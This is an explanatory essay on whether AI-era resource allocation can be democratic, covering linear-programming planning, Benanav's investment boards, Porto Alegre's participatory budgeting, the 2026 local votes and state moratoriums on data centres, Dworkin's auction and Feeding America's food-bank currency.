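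In November 2026 an AI system settled one of the main theoretical questions about such calculations, which was whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists for them. The number of steps such an algorithm needs has a limit that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier methods were only "weakly polynomial", meaning that their limit also depended on how many digits it took to write down the data. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm on 24 November.

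The result matters a great deal to mathematicians but probably less to planners, who seldom know a factory's capacity to more than a few digits. Their calculations are slow because there are so many variables, and a strongly polynomial algorithm can still have a high exponent. If the exponent fell from 3.5 to 2.5, Shalizi's thousand years would become one year, and an exponent of 1 would make it about 17 minutes. Such guarantees are also an imperfect guide to how algorithms perform in practice. Huiberts notes that working versions of the simplex method, an older way of solving linear programmes, rely on tricks that the theory leaves out.

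Linear programmes also assume that each unit takes the same resources to make, however many are made. This is untrue of much of industry. A power station, for example, must be built before it can generate any electricity. Shalizi warns that no general method can quickly find the best plan when production works this way. Planners could settle for a good plan, though, and capable AI systems might be much better than people at finding one.

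A government could plan far fewer than 12 million products. In a follow-up essay, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi agrees that planning is possible with good data, a clear goal and a limited problem, and that more computing power raises the limit on the problem's size. An assembly that allocated only a region's water or grid connections, and left goods such as shoes and ball bearings to the market, would have a far smaller problem to solve.

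### Knowledge and incentives

A faster computer still depends on the data people give it. Shalizi writes that planners can allow for random errors in their data, but that mathematics offers no good way to deal with lies. A factory manager who expects next year's target to depend on this year's reported capacity has a reason to understate that capacity.

Targets can also lead people to make the wrong things. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), on Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, observes that a Soviet manager judged on quantity did better by making ten million defective products than slightly fewer excellent ones. The review considers the poor allocation of supplies a bigger problem than these incentives, and better computing could improve that allocation.

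In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell doubt that AI will cure the failings of bureaucracy. Senior Chinese officials have judged provincial administrators by figures such as economic growth, and the administrators have learned to manipulate the figures. If senior officials relied on AI-written assessments instead, the administrators could doctor the documents that the AI reads. Under Mao, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took grain based on these false reports, and more than 30 million people starved.

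Full automation would remove some of these incentives. Sensors could report a factory's stocks directly, and the machines would have no careers to protect. But the district or ministry that ran the factory might still exaggerate its needs to get a larger share of the electricity.

AI could also collect more of the knowledge Hayek described as scattered among individuals than any statistics office can. Farrell and Shalizi expect language models to be remarkably good at combining facts from different parts of an organisation, such as paper files in Nebraska and statistics from Florida. They worry more about unusual cases. A human official can use an unusual case to rethink a rule, while a model trained to do well on average may confidently misapply it. For the same reason, they say, automated summaries of public comments capture the common themes but miss rare, unexpected points.

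Farrell and Shalizi expect this weakness in every system of this type, including future ones. That seems too strong given how many new proofs AI systems found in 2026. But a mathematician can check a new proof, while a planner who receives one odd complaint about a well has no equally reliable way to tell whether it matters.

### Conflicting aims

The most basic objection in *AI as Social Technology* is that goals conflict. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to divide resources between weapons and civilian goods. A computer could have found the plan that produced the most weapons for a given supply of civilian goods, but someone would still have had to decide how many civilian goods to give up for a tank. Farrell and Shalizi add that officials face such choices at every level, so leaders cannot make them all at the start.

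Citizens could vote on the broad outline of a plan and leave officials to fill in the rest. Shalizi objects that the details involve values too. If voters choose more health care and fewer roads, planners must still decide between a city hospital and ten rural clinics, which the vote didn't settle. Machine advisers would let citizens examine many more of these details than they can today, but each person could still follow only a few, and better information would not make city and rural residents agree.

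Even a plan that everyone supported might disappoint them, because people often misjudge what they will want. Markets correct such mistakes, since producers can see which goods go unsold and make something else. Shalizi considers this feedback essential and knows of no equally good substitute. But markets respond only to wants that people can pay to satisfy, so he would combine markets with much more equal incomes.

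AI might also help leaders get their plans carried out. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell distinguishes two aims that reformers often confuse. Some want AI to make officials obey their leaders, and others want to free officials to respond to the public. A newly elected council might prefer obedience because it would stop officials from quietly ignoring the voters' choices, but the same tools would also serve a leader who had stopped holding elections.

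### Benanav's investment boards

Aaron Benanav, who teaches global development at Cornell University, proposes keeping markets for everyday trade and having elected boards control investment. He introduced the plan in *Beyond Capitalism I* (2025) and defends it in *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, an essay in The Ideas Letter.

His economy has two digital currencies. People receive credits to spend on consumption, and firms use points to pay for supplies and running costs. A firm cannot turn leftover points into personal income or save them to expand, so success in the market does not give anyone control over future investment. Firms that want to make large investments apply to a board for their sector. Its members, who include technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider society, choose the proposals that would most improve people's lives for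 the cost.

A public statistical system, the Data Matrix, would forecast the social and ecological effects of each option, but it would not make decisions. Anyone could petition to add or change an indicator. Committees with renewable five-year mandates would coordinate projects that span several sectors, such as the move to clean energy, and citizens' assemblies would help choose the general approach.

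Benanav gives the example of a school that wants to use AI. Teachers could try existing tools without asking anyone. But a system built for the whole district, with its own hardware and staff, might cost 20 to 30 million points out of an annual education investment budget of 100 million. The board would have to decide whether the system was worth more than the other projects the budget could fund.

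This plan avoids most of the computing problem, because firms would still buy their own supplies. It gives citizens less power over existing machinery, but that would matter little in a fast-growing economy. Once the stock of machinery had doubled three times, seven-eighths of it would be new, and boards would have approved most of that. The incentive problem would remain, because a firm that needed a board's approval to expand would have a strong reason to overstate the benefits of its proposal and would no longer risk its own profits on the forecast.

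Benanav's report *Beyond capitalism* (2026) proposes reaching such an economy through a series of major reforms, each intended to shift the balance of power enough to make the next one possible.

### Morozov's objections

The writer Evgeny Morozov argues in *Socialism After AI* that people discover what they value in a technology by using it. Nobody voted to make chatbots part of everyday life, and people's ideas about authorship and teaching are changing as they use them. A board might require AI systems to be fair, protect privacy and use little energy, but users could still feel that they had no say in the design.

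Morozov would rather fund many different experiments. A city could run AI models trained on local documents in its schools and clinics, under rules set by residents, while a network of artists built models for endangered languages. People would keep, change or abandon these systems as they learned what they wanted.

Benanav replies that such projects also need energy and compute, which they would take from other uses, and that Morozov never explains who would choose between the competing uses. He adds that people would revise their priorities as they saw the results of earlier investments, so his boards would not fix society's values in advance.

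In his response, *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* (2026), Morozov says he never opposed collective control and had asked for public institutions to support experiments on a large scale. He declines to propose a rival blueprint. He argues that procedures cannot make people want the system they belong to, and that Benanav says little about why anyone would fight for investment boards. He repeats a joke credited to Oscar Wilde, that socialism takes up too many evenings. Morozov also argues that what counts as scarce is a product of history, and that an invention can make a hard choice unnecessary.

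They agree that values change and that the public should pay for experiments, but disagree about whether to start by designing a fair way of dividing resources or by creating a way of life that people find attractive.

Benanav's argument about physical resources is stronger than Morozov's. A new kind of battery might one day relieve a shortage of grid connections, but until then two projects cannot use the same connection. Morozov's point about the evenings that participation takes up is harder to dismiss. If few people voted for a board or attended its meetings, organised interests could easily capture it.

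### How Porto Alegre's budget worked

Participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget, offers some evidence on whether people will give up their evenings to attend planning meetings. Porto Alegre, a city of more than a million people in southern Brazil, began it in 1989, after the Workers' Party won control of the city government.

Each year, residents met in open assemblies in the city's 16 districts. They ranked priorities such as sewers, paving and housing, and elected delegates. The city later added assemblies on citywide subjects such as transport and health. After the assemblies, a council of elected residents worked with officials to turn the priorities into an investment plan, which the mayor sent to the city legislature as part of the budget. Most of the city's money went on wages and running costs, so residents mainly decided on new construction.

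The council used a points system to divide the funds for each type of work among districts. A district scored higher if it lacked the service, had more people or had ranked that work highly. For example, districts might be scored from 1 to 4 on each criterion, with need and priority each given a weight of 4 and population a weight of 2.

| District | Need | Priority | Population | Total points | Share of funds |
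|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with few sewers | 4 | 4 | 1 | 34 | 63% |
| Large, with good sewers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 37% |

These scores and weights are illustrative. The real weights worked like the point values in a linear programme. The residents' council could revise them, so citizens controlled part of the formula as well as the list of projects.

About 1,000 people took part in 1990. By the late 1990s, more than 10,000 took part each year, or only about one resident in a hundred, and many of them were poor.

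### Effects on spending and infant mortality

According to a widely cited World Bank account, the share of Porto Alegre's households with water and sewer connections rose from 75 per cent in 1988 to 98 per cent in 1997. Some of this increase might have happened anyway, so studies that compare many cities give better evidence.

*The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil* (Sónia Gonçalves, 2014) compares changes in Brazilian municipalities that adopted participatory budgeting with changes in those that did not, from 1990 to 2004. Comparing changes removes the effect of any lasting differences between the two groups. Adopters raised the share of their budgets spent on health and sanitation by 2 to 3 percentage points, or 20 to 30 per cent of the 1990 average. Their infant deaths fell by 1 to 2 per 1,000 more than elsewhere, or roughly 5 to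 10 per cent of the 1990 rate.

In *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions*, Michael Touchton and Brian Wampler (2014) studied about 250 of Brazil's largest cities over two decades. They found that cities with participatory budgeting spent more on health care and had lower infant mortality, with the largest differences in cities that had kept the process longest. After more than eight years, infant mortality was almost 20 per cent lower. But an earlier study of 220 large cities by Carew Boulding and Wampler (2010) found little sign that participatory budgeting had improved well-being, and suggested that how much money a city had per resident mattered more.

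No study assigned participatory budgeting to cities at random, and a mayor who introduces it may also improve clinics in other ways. It is still plausible that participatory budgeting reduces infant deaths, because sanitation prevents many of the infections that cause them. The evidence suggests that ordinary residents can direct a modest investment budget at least as well as officials, but it covers only sewers and clinics in single cities, which are much simpler than a national energy system.

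### Why the process declined

The Workers' Party lost the mayor's office in the 2004 election, after 16 years in power. The winning candidate had promised to keep participatory budgeting, and the meetings continued. But later administrations gave the process less money and less attention from senior officials, and projects that residents had chosen went unbuilt. In 2017 the city suspended the annual round of assemblies.

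In a 2018 study for the World Resources Institute, Rebecca Abers and colleagues attribute the decline to both weaker political support and financial trouble. No law obliged the mayor to follow the residents' choices. Supporters had preferred this because it let participants rewrite their own rules, but it also let a new mayor withhold money from the process without openly abolishing it. Better planning software would not have made the city pay for the residents' proposals, even if it could have estimated the cost of each one in moments.

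### Citizens' assemblies with money to spend

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot, so it doesn't rely on whoever has time to attend. Most assemblies only give advice, but a few have decided how to spend money.

In 2005 the Chinese township of Zeguo had about 40 million yuan to spend on 30 possible construction projects that would have cost about 137 million. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (James Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes how about 235 randomly chosen residents studied the options, discussed them for a day with experts available, and filled in the same questionnaire before and after. Their support for sewage treatment rose, and the local government went on to fund the 12 projects they ranked highest. Because the residents could not have removed the officials for ignoring the result, this was closer to a consultation that officials chose to follow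 than to democratic control.

An Austrian assembly in 2024 had firmer authority over its money. The heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 randomly selected residents give away €25 million of her inheritance, and over six weekends they divided it among 77 organisations. But giving money to charities creates few losers. An assembly that chose the route of a power line would be deciding for landowners who were not members and might refuse to let the line cross their fields.

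## Local votes, permits and utility rules, seen through data centres

An assembly that chooses the route of a power line can bind landowners who never agreed to it. Supporters of local consent would start with those landowners and with everyone else who would live beside a project or share its water and power supply. They think control over resources begins with people's right to refuse the use of those resources where they live.

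The idea that communities should have a say in whether polluting facilities come to them at all is older than the AI industry. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects it to Black environmental activists in the United States, who have demanded this for generations. Data centres are now the main test of the idea. They draw heavily on local power and sometimes on local water, while most of the people who use their computing live elsewhere.

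### Zoning, referendums and utility rules

A zoning code divides a town into districts and lists the uses each one allows. If no district allows data centres, a developer must ask the council to change the code, and the council can refuse. If the code already allows data centres, a developer who meets the written standards is usually entitled to a permit. Residents therefore have the most power before the council changes the code to allow data centres.

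Many American cities let residents challenge a council's decision by collecting signatures for a referendum. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a proposed $6 billion data centre needed 1,122 valid signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Referendums can usually overturn new local laws, such as a rezoning, but not administrative decisions, such as a building permit. Petitions can also fail because of small errors. The town clerk of Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the properties. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre.

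State agencies usually issue the permits that limit how much water a large user may take. A data centre that is refused a permit can sometimes still be built with a cooling system that uses less water and more electricity.

Grid-connection rules set the order in which applicants get power and what they must pay or prove to join the queue. *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (Krawczyk, 2026) describes another tool, the large-load tariff, a set of special rates and requirements that make large electricity users pay for the grid expansion they cause.

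Without such a tariff, households can end up paying for power lines built for a customer that leaves. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines for one data centre and plans to recover $15 million a year for 20 years. If the data centre closes after five years, $225 million remains unpaid, or $750 for each of 300,000 households. A contract requiring the owner to pay for at least 12 years would cut each household's share to $400.

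Ohio's regulator approved a tariff of this kind for the utility AEP Ohio in 2025. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for connections then fell by more than half, which suggests many developers had not been committed to their projects.

State utility commissions approve these tariffs. Voters elect the commissioners in about ten states, and governors or legislators usually choose them elsewhere, so most residents influence electricity rules only indirectly.

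### Port Washington and Monterey Park

The first referendum of 2026 to restrict data centres took place on 7 April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a suburb of Milwaukee where OpenAI and Oracle were building a $15 billion campus. Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval for large "tax incremental districts". In such a district, a city pays for the roads and pipes a development needs and recovers the money from the extra property tax the development brings in. The rule applies if the property is already worth at least $10 million or the project costs are more than that.

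The vote gave residents control over a subsidy but not over land, so a developer that needed no subsidy could still build without asking them. The measure also came too late to affect the OpenAI and Oracle campus. One of its sponsors, quoted in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026), called it a precedent that other communities could look to.

In the same week, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every incumbent on their city council, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data centre. Voting officials out is ordinary democratic control, but it works better as a warning to other councils than as a way to stop a project that already has its permits.

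Monterey Park, a city of about 60,000 people in Los Angeles County, went further in June, when residents voted by 10,321 to 1,362 (88 per cent) to ban data centres throughout the city. According to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*, the dispute began with a proposal for a 50-megawatt facility that would have paid the city about $5 million a year in tax, or roughly $80 per resident.

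The developer had withdrawn in March and stayed out of the campaign, so the vote was about future proposals. Only another public vote can lift the ban. A local activist quoted by Governing welcomed this because developers could not get the ban overturned by funding friendly council candidates. The council also cannot approve a much quieter and more efficient design without holding a public vote first.

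### The 41 measures of 3 November

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of the results went against the industry. Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

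These results differ greatly in legal force.

| Type of measure | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Granville, Piqua and Urbana, Ohio | no new data centres |
| Power cap | Conneaut, Defiance and Sunbury, Ohio | no data centres above 25 megawatts |
| Referendum on rezoning | Wilmington, Ohio | four sites stay rural and residential |
| Conditions on tax breaks | Perry, Ohio | developers must limit noise and give the village financial guarantees first |
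| Voter approval | Janesville, Wisconsin | residents must approve any project above $450 million on a former factory site |
| Advisory question | communities in Illinois and New Jersey | none in law, though officials may take notice |

A 25-megawatt cap is less strict than a ban but still excludes most of what AI companies want to build, because large AI campuses need hundreds of megawatts. A hospital group or a bank could run its own computers under the cap, which equals the average electricity use of about 20,000 American homes.

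Ohio had 21 of the measures, spread over 18 municipalities. Its local governments had already adopted 125 moratoriums, or temporary halts (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). In an October poll, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

The score of 40 to 1 probably overstates national hostility to data centres, because measures reach the ballot mainly where people are already fighting a project. Mahoney notes that citizens started more than half of them. But opposition across the country seems only slightly weaker. In a Gallup poll from May, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, while Mahoney puts the anti-data-centre vote in the November contests at 77 per cent.

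### Projects that already had permits

A vote against a data centre may not stop a project that has already started. Many American states recognise "vested rights", which protect a developer who has received valid permits and spent substantial money in reliance on them. A later change in the rules then does not apply to that developer's project.

A dispute in Trenton, Ohio, is testing how far this protection goes. The city changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres and began approving plans by the property company Prologis that September. In November 2026, about 80 per cent of voters approved a 25-megawatt cap. The Prologis project would use 250 megawatts. Prologis sued nine days after the vote, arguing that the cap could not lawfully apply to a project on which it had already spent more than $42 million. Lawyers for residents have demanded that the city revoke the project's zoning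 certificate, and the city has promised to defend the cap in court.

In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, the planning commission approved a data centre on 12 November, although the city had tightened its zoning in October. The developers had applied before the change, so the commission had to judge the plan by the old code. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, chose to block a campus already under construction, which could lead to a dispute like Trenton's.

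Courts have good reason to protect developers who followed the rules, since few companies would risk building anything, including housing, if a council could cancel a half-built project at will. But this protection also limits how long residents have to stop a project, and faster construction would leave them less time. In Trenton, residents voted on the data centre 14 months after the first approvals. A company with automated design and robot builders might have finished it by then.

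### Moratoriums in Maine, New York and Oregon

A town can refuse a data centre and still share a river or a power grid with a neighbour that accepts one. Statewide moratoriums deal with that problem, but they also override towns that want the development.

In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed the first such bill, which would have banned data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for a project in the town of Jay. In her veto message, Mills (2026) cited strong support for the project from the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce, and said the bill would have become law with an exemption. The House then voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, about 20 votes short of the required two-thirds (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). Mills did sign a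 separate bill that excludes data centres from the state's business tax incentives.

In July, New York became the first state with a moratorium on large data centres. Its legislature had passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted by executive order instead (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). The order pauses state environmental permits for facilities of at least 50 megawatts for up to a year. In her press release, carried by WebWire as *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, Hochul promises new rules to protect electricity customers, a scheme to secure investment for host communities, and an attempt to repeal sales tax exemptions for very large data centres. *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (Bisnow, 2026) values the affected projects at $10 billion.

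*'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that supporters of AI feared other states would copy New York. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, later paused permits as well. The small town of Umatilla, which has more than 20 data centre projects running or under development, responded in October by declaring a state of emergency. Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026) reports that the city manager warned of millions of dollars in lost tax revenue, and that five of the six councillors supported the declaration, which allows the town to go to court.

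Jay and Umatilla are awkward cases for supporters of local consent. A town's right to refuse seems to imply a right to accept, yet Umatilla's data centres probably affect electricity supply and prices well beyond the town. Oregonians elsewhere can respond only through the state government. Consent therefore has to come from more than one level of government, and somebody has to decide which effects are local enough for a town to settle alone.

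### State and federal attempts to override local rules

American towns get their powers from their states, and a state legislature can usually take those powers back. After San Marcos became the first city in Texas to ban data centres through its zoning code, a state senator promised to challenge the ban, as Hallas (2026) reports in *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*. Several states have overridden local zoning in recent years to allow more housing. According to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), states are unlikely to do the same for data centres because data centres are so unpopular.

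The federal government has less direct power over local land use. The White House's executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) covers federal permits and leaves town zoning in place. Since then, President Trump has relied largely on persuasion. *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom* (Combs, 2026) reports his claim that Hochul opposed data centres for political reasons. A week later, *WATCH LIVE* (Rowe, 2026) reported that Trump would announce that 23 governors had signed a pledge to protect households from data centre costs. In August, he urged communities to accept the projects for their jobs and tax revenue.

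On 10 November, a week after the local votes, Overcash (2026) complained in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the administration already had the legal tools to override state moratoriums but still needed to use them. Courts might not agree that it has those tools.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing Elon Musk's company xAI, which it accuses of illegally running dozens of gas turbines to power a data centre in Mississippi. In June the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss the case. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that by October the department was seeking a declaration that it could end the lawsuit itself. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters when officials fail to act. If the department wins, people who live near a power plant could lose that option whenever the federal government sides with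 the owner.

### Voting by the acre at the Salt River Project

Some electricity users can vote for the people who run their utility. An elected board governs the Salt River Project, Arizona's largest public utility, which supplies power and water to more than 1 million customers around Phoenix. But only landowners can vote, and in most contests their number of votes depends on how much land they own.

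Each acre counts as one vote, so a farmer with 100 acres has 400 times as many votes as someone with a house on a quarter of an acre. A tenant who pays the same electricity bill has no vote. For four of the 14 board seats, each landowner has one vote regardless of acreage. The system dates from the early twentieth century, when farmers pledged their land as security for a dam. The US Supreme Court upheld it in 1981 by five votes to four.

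The April 2026 election drew national attention because the board had to decide what to do with retiring coal plants. Turning Point USA, a conservative organisation, endorsed candidates who wanted to convert the plants to gas. Environmental groups backed a rival group, the Clean Energy Team. Landowners cast four times as many ballots as in 2024. The conservative candidates won the board's presidency and vice-presidency, but the Clean Energy Team won a majority of the board's seats.

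These voters influenced how a major utility will produce its power, which a town cannot do by rejecting a building. But this is only partly democratic control, because most of the votes were allocated by land ownership rather than per person. If land ownership became more concentrated, control of the utility would too, even if every household depended on it for electricity.

### The case for accepting data centres

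Developers point first to tax revenue. In Umatilla, city staff told the council that the state's pause could complicate borrowing for a new police station. After the Monterey Park vote, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Governing that the ban signalled that the area was "closed for business", including to other large employers. The revenue argument is stronger than the jobs argument, since a data centre employs many people during construction but few afterwards.

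Tax breaks weaken both arguments. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 40 states subsidise data centres, most often by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Texas and Virginia each lose more than $1 billion a year this way, and at least 14 states do not disclose the cost. A town may still gain from a project that loses its state money, because the town collects property tax while the state gives up sales tax.

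Supporters also say that a data centre benefits people far beyond the place that hosts it. The investor Kevin O'Leary has presented a project in Utah as a way to rival China in technology. The same argument can be made on a smaller scale. If a data centre were worth $1 million to each of 100 neighbouring towns, including its host, but imposed $10 million of noise and higher bills on the host, the towns would gain $90 million overall. The host would lose $9 million, however, so any town asked to host it would vote against it.

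The developer could solve this by paying the host $15 million, which would leave the host $6 million better off. Perry's guarantees and Hochul's community investment plan are attempts at such a bargain. It works only if residents think money can make up for the harm. Poorer towns would also tend to accept payments that richer ones refused, and environmental activists already complain that companies put data centres in marginalised communities.

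### Pidot's "Participatory Abundance"

Each permit, hearing and referendum gives somebody a chance to delay a project. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's *Abundance* (2025) argues that such procedures have made it too hard for American governments to build housing, railways and clean energy. The long waits for power lines support this argument, and so does the fact that residents can block wind and solar farms with many of the same tools they use against data centres.

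The law professor Justin Pidot wants to build more but thinks that removing procedures would backfire. In an article that Solum (2026) presents in *Pidot on Participatory Abundance*, Pidot argues that Americans already distrust their government and that building more of the wrong things would deepen that distrust, especially if people felt shut out. Pidot cites the growing opposition to data centres as evidence.

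Pidot thinks public participation should have only two purposes, to give officials information and to make the public see their decisions as legitimate. Lawyers often defend it on other grounds, such as empowering communities or stopping industries from capturing the agencies that regulate them. Pidot thinks participation cannot reliably achieve those aims, and that rules written to achieve them produce slow, legalistic procedures that leave people more alienated.

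One of Pidot's examples is the rule that agencies must respond to public comments. This requirement encourages everyone to write with a future lawsuit in mind. Pidot would relax it so that agencies could find more meaningful ways to involve the public.

This is a good argument for better consultation, but officials could still ignore what they heard. Voters can punish a town council for that, as they did in Festus, but they cannot do the same to a federal agency. People might also regard a procedure as legitimate even if they have no effect on its result.

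A referendum avoids some of the delay that worries both sides, because it can settle in a day what lawsuits might take years to decide. A county could ask voters to approve a map of where data centres may go, along with limits on noise, water and power, and then quickly permit any project that complied. Residents would make the important choice early, and developers would know where they could build. But most people pay attention only when a project threatens their own neighbourhood.

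### Whether refused projects move elsewhere

Local opposition has changed some projects. The Monterey Park developer withdrew, and O'Leary said the Utah data centre would shrink after state lawmakers demanded cuts. In Bethlehem, the builders said they were trying to meet as many of the new zoning requirements as possible, though the law did not oblige them to. The fate of a possible Amazon project in Sunbury, Ohio, was still unclear after residents approved their cap.

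It is harder to tell whether refused projects move to other towns. Moving is easier for a data centre than for a mine, because many places have flat land and a power line nearby.

Even widespread refusal may not keep a project out of a region. If a developer has ten suitable towns to choose from, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will accept. With 30 towns, the chance is 96 per cent. A local veto therefore gives residents much more control over where a data centre goes than over whether anyone builds it. They would have more influence if only two or three sites in the country could supply enough power, since a developer refused at one would have few alternatives.

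### What the computing is for

Residents who accept a data centre rarely have any say in how its owner uses it. The measures of 2026 set limits on power, noise, cost and location, so a zoning officer would treat a 20-megawatt building used to design cancer drugs the same as one used to generate advertisements. A single building may do both on the same day. A complete ban keeps the land and electricity available for other uses, but it blocks computing that residents would welcome along with computing they would not.

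Local governments have more influence where they own the land. In November, voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to allow data centres in an area that includes a city-owned site, and Janesville's new rule covers a site that the city can sell or lease. A city that leased out such land could ask for more than rent, such as a tenth of the computing for local clinics and schools, and could end the lease if the tenant broke the agreement. To enforce this, it would need access to the tenant's records and someone able to understand them.

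It is less clear that a town should decide what the other nine-tenths are for. A few thousand residents bear the noise and share the water supply, so they have a strong claim to limit both. They have no better claim than anyone else to decide whether the machines should work on medicine, entertainment or weapons, since those choices affect people across the country and beyond. A national legislature could decide on behalf of more of those people, but it would be much further from the residents who live next to the building.

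## Giving individuals their own budgets and AI agents

A national vote on what data centres should compute would bind the people who lost it. Some thinkers would rather give each person a direct claim on resources that they could use or trade without winning a majority. Cash dividends leave people to bid against richer neighbours, and participatory budgets require residents to agree on one list of projects. A personal budget of electricity, water or compute might avoid both problems, at least for things that people can divide.

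### Dworkin's auction

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described the purest version in a 1981 essay. In it, shipwreck survivors land on an empty island and want to share it equally. Each gets the same number of clamshells to bid for land, animals and everything else. Prices change until everything has a buyer and nobody wants to run the auction again.

Dworkin judged the result by the "envy test", which a division passes if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to their own. An *Editors' Note* to a later essay by the economist Hal Varian credits the idea to Varian and Duncan Foley. The auction should pass the test because everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so anyone who preferred a neighbour's bundle could have bought it. *Dworkin on equality*, a set of Pomona College course notes, calls this a novel defence of markets, which people usually see as a source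 of inequality.

More than one division can pass the envy test. Suppose two survivors have 100 shells each and the island has an orchard, a beach and ten goats. One survivor much prefers the orchard and the other the beach. If the orchard costs 40 shells, the beach 60 and each goat 10, the orchard's buyer can also buy six goats and the beach's buyer four. If the orchard costs 60 and the beach 40, the orchard's buyer gets four goats and the beach's buyer six. Neither survivor would swap bundles in either case, so the test doesn't determine who should get six goats and who should get four.

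Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, argues that the auction and the envy test have no conceptual connection. The auction can certainly fail the envy test when a resource is indivisible. If both survivors want the island's only boat more than anything else, both will bid all their shells, and the loser will envy the winner. A town's only good site for a power station raises the same problem.

The survivors' equality would also fade as they farmed, traded and fell ill. Dworkin would therefore let them buy insurance against disability and lack of talent before they knew who would need it. Full automation would make differences in talent matter less, since few people would live on their wages, but a disabled person might still prefer someone else's health and resources to any insurance payment. Dworkin intended the auction only as a thought experiment.

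### Feeding America's currency

The American charity Feeding America has come close to this. It passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks, which since 2005 have bid for it with a currency the charity invented. Canice Prendergast, an economist who helped design the system, explains in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017) that the charity previously kept a queue, based on how much food each food bank had received relative to the number of poor people in its area. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept a truckload, and it lost its place even if it refused.

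The charity once offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, whose warehouse was already full of them. The charity supplied only about a quarter of the food that food banks received and knew little about the rest, so it faced a small version of the problem Hayek saw in central planning.

The committee that redesigned the system decided against real money because food banks in wealthy areas could raise more of it. It created a currency called shares, which can only buy food in the charity's auctions. Food banks submit sealed bids twice each weekday for about 50 truckloads a day, and the winner pays what it bid. At midnight the charity divides the shares spent that day among all the food banks in proportion to need. If food banks spent 10,000 shares, one with 2 per cent of the total need gets 200.

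Food banks can also auction their own food and keep the shares they earn. They can bid a negative price for most unpopular loads, which means the charity gives them shares to take the food.

John Arnold, a committee member who ran a food bank in Michigan, opposed the idea at first. "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," he told Prendergast. Many directors feared that the details of a market would favour stronger food banks, so the committee added protections for smaller ones.

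| Protection | Problem it addressed | Use up to 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, with food listed two hours ahead | large food banks could assign staff to bid at the last moment | every auction |
| Joint bids | a small food bank may not need a whole truckload | 1.2 to 2 per cent of winning bids |
| Interest-free credit | the best loads could cost more than a small food bank's balance | about 11 per cent of winning bids from 2008 |
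| Bidding by the charity's staff | some directors had never bid online | only during directors' holidays |
| Appeals committee | the formula might miss some needs | never met |

The prices revealed needs that the charity had not known about. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because most food banks already had plenty of produce. Prendergast calls food banks "food poor" if they bought less of the expensive food than average. These food banks received 66 per cent more cheap food than under the queue, and 10 per cent more expensive food, partly because better-supplied food banks left shares unspent. Arnold became one of the system's keenest users.

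The total supply also grew, by more than 50 million pounds in the first year according to the 2017 article. Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* puts the rise at roughly 100 million pounds around the time of the launch. Food banks' own sales added only about 12 million pounds a year, and nobody ran the old queue alongside the auctions for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the growth the new system caused. There is stronger evidence that the new system sent food to better places, because food banks chose very different mixes once they could choose. The auctions were still running in late 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

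Such currencies are rare, and Prendergast gives two reasons why this one worked. More than a million pounds of food arrives every day, so a food bank that loses an auction can soon try again, and food banks last long enough to make saving worthwhile. Electricity and water also arrive daily, so a similar currency might suit them. It would suit land much less well, because a particular house on the bay might come up for sale once in 20 years, and an elderly bidder could not wait for the next sale.

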